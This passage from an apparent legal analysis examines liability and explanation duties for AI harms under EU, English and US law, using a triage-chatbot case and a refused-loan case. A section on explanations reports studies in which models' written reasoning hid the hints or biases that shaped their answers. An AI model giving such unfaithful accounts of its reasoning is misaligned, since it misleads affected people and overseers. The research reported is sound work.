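Hacker and Holweg point out that tests of a retrieval system often check its answers against its own database. A chatbot that accurately repeats outdated guidance from that database will pass.

### A library of original models

Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository to which model providers would submit reference copies, so that the original models remain available for testing. Unlike the EU's existing database of high-risk systems, which contains only descriptions, the repository would hold the models themselves. Providers would not submit training data, which is too large and sensitive to upload. Storage would be manageable because, at two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model in the triage case would take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

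Companies would have a reason to take part. If a provider had not registered a reference copy, the law would presume that its original model was defective or, in a claim based on carelessness, that the provider was at fault. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that the original model does not produce the harmful output. It would not have to publish the model to do so, because it could use verifiable documents or show its evidence to a neutral third party bound to secrecy. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that the presumption needs new legislation, because courts are unlikely to infer it from a voluntary scheme. They also suggest a second register in which modifiers would record the main features of their changes.

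The presumption puts the burden on the only company that can reliably test the original model, and it would give the triage patient a defendant even if the integrator had kept no copy. The proposal does not resolve the risk of theft from the repository. A single store of many companies' most valuable models would be an obvious target, and a leading developer might accept the presumption rather than risk a leak. An escrow arrangement, in which each provider keeps its own sealed copy and an outside body checks that it is genuine, would achieve much the same. Under either arrangement, an investigator would still need the integrator's fine-tuned version and the prompts and documents from the day of the harm.

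### Tracing a failure through several agents

Tracing a failure becomes harder when a product's work is divided among AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps. One agent might take the patient's history, another look up the medical guidance and a third decide how urgent the case is, and each could come from a different company. Researchers have tested whether AI can identify the agent that caused a failure from the task's log.

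In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a dataset of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Models were better at finding the agent when shown the entire log at once, but better at finding the error when they went through the log step by step.

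Later methods improved on this by examining what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) has a model infer why an agent acted as it did, propose a minimal correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It correctly identified the faulty step in 47.5% of failures in the automatically generated systems and 29.3% in the more complex hand-built ones, compared with 16.7% and 12.1% for the baseline. *AgenTracer* (2025) created training examples by replaying failed tasks with corrected actions and inserting errors into successful ones. A small model trained on these examples outperformed much larger commercial models by up to 18%.

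AI models have improved considerably since these experiments, so current systems may well do better. A tool that is right about half the time can suggest where an investigator should look, but a court should not rely on it to decide a case. The tests were easier than a real dispute in one respect, because the model had a log of what every agent did. When the agents belong to separate companies, the log may show only what one company's agent sent to the next. However, an investigator who can rerun the system with one agent's action corrected has much better evidence than a model that can only read the log.

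### When the cause stays uncertain

If the investigation does not establish the cause, a court still has to decide the claim. English law has several ways of dealing with an uncertain cause, and *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, discusses how they would work for AI. It is a statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of legal experts that gives opinions on how English law applies to new technology, and it covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya expects it to be persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

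Under the usual "but for" test, a claimant must prove that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that the test can apply to AI, and that in many cases AI's autonomy makes no difference to what caused the loss. The patient in the triage case would have to prove that a careful company's chatbot would have advised urgent care, and that the patient would then have gone to hospital in time to avoid the loss.

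Hacker and Holweg compare the fine-tuned model with the original, but an English court would compare it with the model that careful fine-tuning would have produced. An expert might have to train that model, for instance by removing the faulty records from the data and repeating the fine-tuning. Suppose the careful version gave the wrong advice 4% of the time and the real one 18%. If the carelessness only ever added mistakes, it accounts for 14 of every 18 mistakes, so there is a 78% chance that it caused the one in dispute. On the same assumption, the chance passes 50% whenever carelessness more than doubles the failure rate. English judges have been wary of relying on such figures alone, notably in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an asbestos case.

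The taskforce does expect experiments of this kind, and thinks experts can fill some gaps in the evidence by rerunning prompts and varying the circumstances. If records are missing because of the defendant's own breach, the court can also judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains this principle of "claimant benevolence", which comes from *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). An integrator that should have logged the chatbot's inputs but did not could lose a close case because of the gap. The principle is less useful against a model provider that had no duty to keep the missing record.

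Material contribution to damage deals with a different problem, in which several wrongdoers together caused the harm but none of their actions was necessary or sufficient on its own. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) relays the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that carelessly discharge the same amount into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. If there were three plants, and the waste from any two would have been enough, each could argue that the river would have been polluted without it, and under a strict "but for" test none would be liable. The doctrine prevents that result, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.

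It would not be needed for the hospital's instruction and the integrator's fine-tuning in the earlier example. Removing either one lowers the failure rate from 18% to 0.5%, so both would probably pass the "but for" test. The patient would still have to show that each company had been careless.

The Fairchild exception departs furthest from the usual test for causation. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Scientists could not establish whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that a worker need only prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. According to Mandagere, the taskforce suggests that a court might also depart from the usual test if an AI system's opacity made it scientifically impossible to show what would have happened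 without the carelessness.

A court may be reluctant to take that step. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby lost most of its sight after a hospital gave it too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the damage. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was to blame, and in *Fairchild* it left that decision standing. All the employers in *Fairchild* had exposed their workers to the same substance, whereas a gap in a model's training data, a bad instruction and an outdated document are different kinds of hazard, which is closer to *Wilsher*. A defendant could also argue that proof is difficult but not impossible, because a replay is possible.

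Even if the patient won under *Fairchild*, they might not receive full compensation. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each defendant's share of the damages to the proportion of the risk it had created. Parliament reversed that result the same year, but only for mesothelioma. If a court extended the exception to the triage case and both companies had been careless, it could divide the damages using the middle row of the replay table. There, the original model accounts for 8 points of the 18% failure rate and the fine-tuning for 10, so the model provider would owe €400,000 and the integrator €500,000. If the integrator could not pay, the patient could not collect its share from the model provider.

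## Who must explain a decision to the person it affected?

People refused a loan by their bank usually want to know why long before anyone has investigated the cause. The law usually requires the deployer, here the bank, to explain the decision, even if the bank bought the applicant's credit score from another company and does not know how that company calculated it. The EU's highest court has therefore extended the duty to explain to the company that calculates the score. US credit law gives separate tasks to the lender and the company that supplies the credit report.

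### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, as currently published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lets an affected person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan or job application could qualify.

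The triage patient might not be entitled to an explanation. Even if the chatbot counts as a triage system under Annex III, the hospital arguably made no decision, because the chatbot told the patient to wait and the patient waited. If hospital staff had used the chatbot's output to put the patient at the back of a queue, the hospital would have made a decision that it had to explain.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union left it out of the provisions it postponed in July 2026. But like the duty to report incidents, it probably covers nothing until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The exemption for older systems also applies to deployers, so a private bank could still be using a 2027 scoring system years later without owing anyone an explanation under the Act.

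Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Shortly before the Act's adoption, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned how much Article 86 would add if data protection law already contained a right to an explanation, but concluded that it could still be useful. The main advantage of Article 86 is that it covers decisions in which a person had the final say, whereas the data protection right discussed below covers only solely automated decisions.

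BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human supervision, so that they can complain to an authority. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly whenever they refuse an explanation.

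This would make the right more useful, but a bank can report reliably only on its own conduct, such as whether an employee checked the refusal. The company that built the scoring system knows how well it tested the software. Article 13 of the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that include, "where applicable", information on the system's ability to explain its output. A bank may therefore learn that its system cannot explain individual scores, which does not help the applicant. Complaints also need an authority to receive them. In summer 2026, only a limited number of countries had notified the Commission of their contact points, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

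### When the score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

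These rights are hard to use when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. For example, a lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She challenged that rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's highest court.

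The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

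The Court was also concerned about who had the information needed to explain the score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have made one, so OQ could not have demanded an explanation from it. And the lender could not have given her one, because lenders generally do not know how the score was calculated.

Besides giving SCHUFA a duty to explain, the ruling made its scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, since the relevant statute regulated how companies use scores but not how they calculate them.

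Oddly, a scoring company's duties under this test depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose it sells the same score to two banks. One automatically refuses everyone below a cut-off, while staff at the other weigh the score against other evidence. The scoring company would owe an explanation to the first bank's applicants but perhaps not to the second's, and it may not know which bank does which.

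### What counts as an explanation

In the next major case, an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019.

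That judgment was final, but CK still did not get her explanation. The agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of what it had told the phone company. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that this information was enough, and CK went back to court.

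The court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to list scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that CK could check its answer.

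In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The controller must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The controller must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK, the person assessed, how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the credit agency's account did not match its actual assessment, it also had to explain the difference.

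The Court also held that a controller cannot decide for itself whether to withhold an explanation that it believes would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The applicant may still never see the formula. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. The procedure can be slow. The Court ruled more than five years after CK had won her final judgment, and the case then returned to Vienna.

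Neither case involved a score built on another company's foundation model. But if complexity is no excuse for a scoring company, buying the complex part from another company probably wouldn't be one either.

### How US credit law divides the work

US law requires a lender to explain its own decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It must normally do this within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

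The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The refusal letter must state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. SCHUFA took a similar position in Germany, but in the United States the law requires the lender to tell the applicant this.

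If a consumer disputes an entry in a credit report, the credit reporting agency must reinvestigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report showed a growing balance and a debt written off as a loss, even though her card issuer had credited the late fees and interest back to her. She alleged that three agencies had failed to reinvestigate properly, and a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss her claim, which she still has to prove.

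Although this division gives each company a task that suits what it knows, the duty to reinvestigate covers only the data. An applicant can make an agency correct a wrong income figure, but nobody has to reinvestigate whether the model gave a correct figure too much weight.

### Are AI hiring companies reporting agencies?

The FCRA also covers reports used in hiring. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report from a consumer reporting agency, and must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. These rules apply to an AI company's assessments only if the company is such an agency, which broadly means that it is paid to assemble or evaluate information about people and supply reports on them to others.

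Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, say that Eightfold AI is a consumer reporting agency. They allege that it collects data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells candidate-ranking tools to large employers without giving applicants a chance to correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). Its customers include Microsoft and Chevron. The software allegedly scores a candidate's likelihood of success from 0 to 5, according to *AI hiring tools and consumer reports*. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that it also applies labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before a human looks at the application.

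The applicants sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026, and the case later moved to a federal court. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the software analyses information consumers themselves provide. The court had not ruled by the end of April.

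Much may depend on where the data came from. Eightfold looks like an ordinary software supplier if it only helps an employer sort the CVs it has received, but more like a credit bureau if it adds information from elsewhere and sells an assessment of each person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in 2024 guidance that hiring scores could be consumer reports, but withdrew the guidance in 2025.

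Whether the FCRA applies matters more to job applicants than to loan applicants, because US federal law does not generally require an employer to explain why it rejected someone. If the FCRA does not apply, a job applicant may have no right to an explanation from either company.

### One refused loan, three companies

Suppose a bank automatically refuses anyone who scores below 600, and an applicant scores 540. The bank buys its scores from a vendor whose system uses another company's foundation model to read bank statements. The applicant earns €3,000 a month, but the model misclassified €1,000 of freelance pay as gifts from relatives, so the system recorded an income of €2,000. With the correct figure, the score would have been 620.

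| Company | What it can truthfully say | What it may be unable to say |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The score was 540, the minimum is 600 and no employee reviewed the refusal | Why the score was 540, unless the vendor supplies reasons |
| Vendor | The system recorded an income of €2,000, and with €3,000 the score would have been 620 | Why the model mistook the payments for gifts |
| Model provider | What the model is designed to do and which weaknesses its tests found | Why this applicant was refused, because it knows neither the score nor the bank's minimum |

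The applicant needs the vendor's explanation because it reveals the mistake. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the vendor probably has to give it, since the bank follows the score automatically. The AI Act requires the model provider to give information to the vendor, but not an explanation to the applicant.

If the bank's staff genuinely consider each application and sometimes lend to people with low scores, the vendor's score may no longer count as an automated decision. Once Article 86 applies, the applicant can ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank may have only the number 540. More human involvement could therefore make the vendor's explanation harder to get. The applicant would still have the GDPR's general right to see their personal data, whether or not the decision was automated. If the vendor disclosed the recorded income of €2,000, the applicant could spot the error without knowing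 anything about the model.

In the United States, the bank would have to give a reason such as insufficient income, so it would need the vendor to supply reasons along with the score. If the vendor is a reporting agency, the applicant could also require it to reinvestigate the income figure. But a vendor that only reads statements the applicant uploaded for the bank could use Eightfold's defence.

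### Explanations that sound right but are wrong

An explanation can also be false even if it is clear and complete. The European Commission, arguing for the AI Act, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Large language models can also produce a convincing explanation when asked, even if it does not reflect how they reached the answer.

A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested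 models on hiring decisions. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial groups or between men and women, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments, so the figures may not apply to current systems. The experiments still show why a vendor should not simply ask its model to explain an applicant's score of 540 and forward the reply. The Court of Justice requires an account of the principles "actually applied", and a plausible story made up afterwards would not meet that requirement.

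Someone may still be able to explain the refusal, because the reasons for a decision are different from an account of a model's internals. A loan officer can likewise say that an applicant's income was too low without describing what happened in the officer's own brain. The law requires reasons of this kind. The Court did not require Dun & Bradstreet to explain every step of its calculation, and the official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

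A vendor can establish such reasons by experiment. In the loan example, it could change the recorded income from €2,000 to €3,000, recalculate the score and see it rise from 540 to 620. This result doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. Karvonen and Marks found the hiring bias similarly, by changing details that indicated an applicant's race or sex and comparing the decisions.

Experiments can still be incomplete, because they show the influence only of factors that somebody thought to vary. Several changes might also have lifted the applicant's score above 600. If moving to a different postcode would have done so too, a vendor that mentioned only income would be telling the truth but leaving out the more troubling fact. The commentary on Regulation B addresses this by requiring lenders to disclose every principal reason for a refusal. The Court of Justice did not specify which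 changes a company must test or report.

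## Whom can an injured person claim from under EU product liability law?

If a patient in the EU is harmed by following a chatbot's bad advice, their most promising claim is usually that the chatbot was a defective product, because this does not require proof that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) rewrote the rules for these claims to account for software and AI. It covers products that companies first supply or put into use after 8 December 2026, while a directive from 1985 continues to cover older ones. The original wording, "after 9 December", left products launched on that day under neither directive until a correction in May 2026.

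A directive does not apply directly to companies, so each member state has to pass its own law. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In a country that is late, an injured person may have to rely on the older law, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

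Suppose that the integrator in the triage case first sells its chatbot in 2027, in a country that has passed its law.

### Is the chatbot a defective product?

Software is a product under the directive, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, and the integrator might argue that a chatbot's advice is only information, citing a 2021 case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*. *Krone* had printed a health column that advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed it was injured. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

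That argument is weaker for a chatbot. A columnist wrote the horseradish tip and the newspaper only printed it, but triage software generates its advice when it runs, and the directive's preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The European Union's example is a smoke alarm, and a triage chatbot that misses a heart attack fails in much the same way.

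A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts take all the circumstances into account, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn after its sale and the likely effect of other products connected to it. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not protect the integrator from liability, because a warning alone does not make a defective product safe. The release of a better version does not prove that the earlier one was defective.

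The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. A chatbot that gave the wrong advice in 18% of replays of a heart attack conversation would be hard to defend. If the rate were 0.5%, the case would be much closer, because the public doesn't expect even a triage nurse to be right every time. Under the preamble, a court could also find a product defective because another from the same production series has proved defective. This passage concerns products such as life-sustaining medical devices, but all copies of one software version are identical, so one patient's successful claim could make later claims easier.

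The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. Compensation includes all financial losses resulting from such damage, so the triage patient can claim lost income and the cost of care, up to the full €900,000. National law determines whether the patient can also claim for pain and suffering. Only people can claim, not companies, but an insurer that has paid for the patient's treatment may be able to take over the claim.

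### Who can be liable

| Possible defendant | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It developed the defective product, had someone develop it, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on it |
| Component manufacturer | Its defective component made the product defective |
| Substantial modifier | It made a major change outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplied the product or put it into use |
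| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer of the product or component is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider (a company that stores and ships goods for others) | The manufacturer is outside the EU, and there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request |
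| Online platform | The same as for a distributor, if consumers would reasonably think that the platform or a trader under its control supplied the product |

The integrator developed the chatbot, so it is the manufacturer. The hospital normally is not, but it could become one by putting its name on the chatbot in a way that suggested the hospital had made it. A hospital that builds an AI tool for its own use is also a manufacturer, even if it is publicly funded, because the preamble treats products made for a publicly funded service as commercial.

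Many foundation models come from companies outside the EU. The AI Act generally requires those companies to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and the directive's definition of a representative seems wide enough to include one appointed under the Act. A firm hired to deal with regulators could therefore be liable for an injury the model caused. This would help a patient who could not easily sue in California, provided the representative had the money or insurance to pay.

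Denmark plans to keep stricter rules for distributors. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Danish distributor would have to prove it was not at fault. Reed Smith questions whether this rule is compatible with the directive, which generally forbids national rules stricter or more lenient than its own.

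### When a foundation model is a component

A component can be any physical or digital item integrated into a product or connected to it. It can also be a "related service", a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

A model that the integrator downloads and builds into the chatbot is clearly a component. The model still appears to qualify if the chatbot reaches it through an API, because the directive treats software as a product even when a company supplies it as an online service. The model also fits the definition of a related service, since the chatbot cannot answer without it. The preamble excludes internet access from that definition because a manufacturer cannot reasonably be expected to control it.

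The integrator is liable for a defective component only if the component's connection to the chatbot was within the integrator's control. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls the integration of a component if it carries out the integration itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. The integrator wrote the software that sends patients' messages to the model, so the connection is within its control even though the model runs on another company's servers. If its contract allows the provider to update the model, it has probably consented to the updates too.

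Under this definition, an integrator cannot escape liability by running the most important part of its product on someone else's servers. But it is not liable for everything a customer might connect to the product. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid it. If the hospital connected its own document search tool to the chatbot and the tool retrieved outdated guidance, the integrator could argue that the tool was outside its control.

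The model provider's liability is narrower than the integrator's. The patient must show that the model itself was defective and that it made the chatbot defective. It is hard to say how much safety the public can expect from a model sold for writing essays, checking code and answering customers. The patient would argue that people foreseeably ask such a model medical questions, and that a ban on those questions in the terms of use is not decisive.

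The provider could respond with a defence available only to component manufacturers, who are not liable if the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. Using a general-purpose model for emergency triage was the integrator's design decision. A replay showing that the original model handles the conversation correctly would strongly support this defence, but the defence could still succeed if the model made the same mistake, because a model can be safe enough for general use but unsuitable for triage.

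Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. An integrator that builds an exempt model into its chatbot is liable for the model's defects and cannot share the liability with the developer. Some free models are not exempt, because a company can give products away as part of a commercial activity. The preamble says that software is commercial if its supplier charges for it or, in most cases, takes personal data in exchange. The preamble does not address a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud services.

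### Is a new provider also a new manufacturer?

Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act by modifying a model should also count as a new manufacturer under the directive. The directive's definition of a substantial modification adopts the test in product safety law where that law has one. The directive's preamble refers to the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products. But the AI Act is also product safety law and deals with AI more specifically, so Hacker and Holweg conclude that its definition should take priority. Otherwise, a company that modified an AI system would face one test if the system was inside a consumer product and another if it was not.

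A single test would be simpler for companies and courts, but the two categories do not match as neatly as this suggests.

A company that modifies an AI model can become a manufacturer under the directive without becoming a provider under the AI Act. The AI Act defines a substantial modification only for AI systems, and the Commission's one-third compute test for models does not bind courts. If product safety law contains no threshold for models, the directive's test applies. A modification is substantial under that test if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. The integrator's fine-tuning used far less compute than the Commission's test requires, but it could meet the directive's test if it raised the rate of dangerous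 advice from zero to 18%.

Under the Commission's approach, strictly matching the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive would mean that almost nobody became a model's manufacturer by fine-tuning it. Hacker and Holweg largely avoid this problem because their own test for who counts as a new provider is based on risk as well as compute.

The AI Act's test for systems may not work for a chatbot first sold in 2027 either. The test depends partly on whether the first provider foresaw the change in its conformity assessment, and the Act will not require such an assessment until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a court might have to use the directive's own test.

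A company can also become a provider under the AI Act without becoming a manufacturer under product liability law. If a hospital's staff used a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency patients, the AI Act could make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system. But the hospital would not have changed the software, so it is doubtful that this use would count as modifying a product.

Under the directive, anyone who modifies a product becomes a manufacturer only if they made the change outside the original manufacturer's control, and control includes authorising or consenting to a modification. A model provider that sells a fine-tuning service has arguably authorised its customers' modifications. If so, the customer would not become a manufacturer under this rule, and the model provider could not escape liability by proving that the defect arose after it supplied the model.

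Hacker and Holweg want the opposite result, in which only the modifier is liable if the modification alone caused the harm. They acknowledge that the rule's other conditions must be met, and their examples assume that the original provider no longer has any control over the modified model. A court could also reach their result by deciding that a general permission to fine-tune does not authorise every change a customer makes. That reading is reasonable for a model that anyone can download and alter, but less convincing if the provider runs the fine-tuning on its own servers and charges for it.

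The integrator in the triage case is liable for the chatbot however courts resolve this question, because it developed the chatbot. The answer matters more for a company that only fine-tunes a model and passes it on, or for a hospital that retrains a finished chatbot.

A new manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. The defence is easy to apply to a van with a new engine and faulty old brakes. It can be harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning may have changed parameters throughout the model. Some methods leave the original parameters unchanged and add a small set of new ones, but the model uses both to produce its answers.

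### Proving the claim

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose its relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may see a document. It can also require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form.

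The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a patient who sues only the integrator cannot use it to obtain the model provider's test results. National law might help, but the surest way to obtain them under the directive is to sue the model provider as well. The available evidence may also vary by country. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft law would let courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would not require new material and would rule out fines for enforcing disclosure orders.

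Article 10 then allows the court to presume a defect or a causal link in five situations:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence that it had to disclose | Defect | The integrator withholds its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | The chatbot lacks a logging function that the law requires |
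| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | Defect | Uncertain, since one wrong answer is less obvious than the preamble's example of an exploding glass bottle |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Delayed treatment worsened the heart attack |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Tests suggest a fault in the chatbot, but experts cannot explain its answer |

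The last presumption matters most for AI. The preamble lists machine learning among the technologies that can make proof excessively difficult, and says a claimant should not have to explain how an AI system works. The patient still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and would lose with only a bad outcome and a suspicion. According to the preamble, the rule is meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof, so Hacker and Holweg overstate its effect when they call it a far-reaching reversal.

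The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, the integrator might use hospital records to show that the patient could not have reached treatment in time. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the required difficulty in less demanding terms, so the last presumption could be easier to use in those countries.

### The integrator's defences

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. However, it remains liable for a later defect caused by software or a related service within its control, including an update, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the model provider replaced the model in March and the chatbot began to miss heart attacks in April, the integrator could not use the chatbot's good record in February as a defence.

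Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. An integrator whose chatbot failed 18% of the time on a common set of symptoms would struggle to prove this, because ordinary testing would have revealed the problem. The defence would be more plausible for a rare fault that no known test could detect. Countries can exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith.

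A contract cannot limit what the defendant owes the injured person. If the patient could use the chatbot only after accepting terms that excluded the integrator's liability for medical advice, those terms would not defeat the claim. National law cannot cap the compensation either.

An injured person has three years to start a claim, counted from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that could be liable. This helps people who learn only later that several companies were involved. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product first went on sale, or after a substantial modification, but can last 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

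### Who bears the loss in the end

If the integrator and the model provider are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable for the €900,000, and national law governs how they share it afterwards.

The hospital's conduct does not reduce what these companies owe the patient. Suppose the hospital carelessly ignored complaints about the chatbot, and the patient carelessly waited several more hours after the pain got much worse. If a court finds the patient 10% responsible, it may reduce the compensation to €810,000. The integrator must pay all of that even if the hospital was partly to blame. The integrator could try to recover some of it from the hospital, but only if national law allows, because the directive's right of recourse covers only companies that are liable under it.

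A product's manufacturer must bear the whole loss if it agreed by contract not to seek recourse against the maker of a software component, and that maker was a small enterprise when it first supplied the software. A small enterprise, counted together with any linked companies, has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A company that can train a 70-billion-parameter model is unlikely to qualify, but a small firm that fine-tunes models for integrators might. The patient can still sue the small company, because the waiver binds only the manufacturer.

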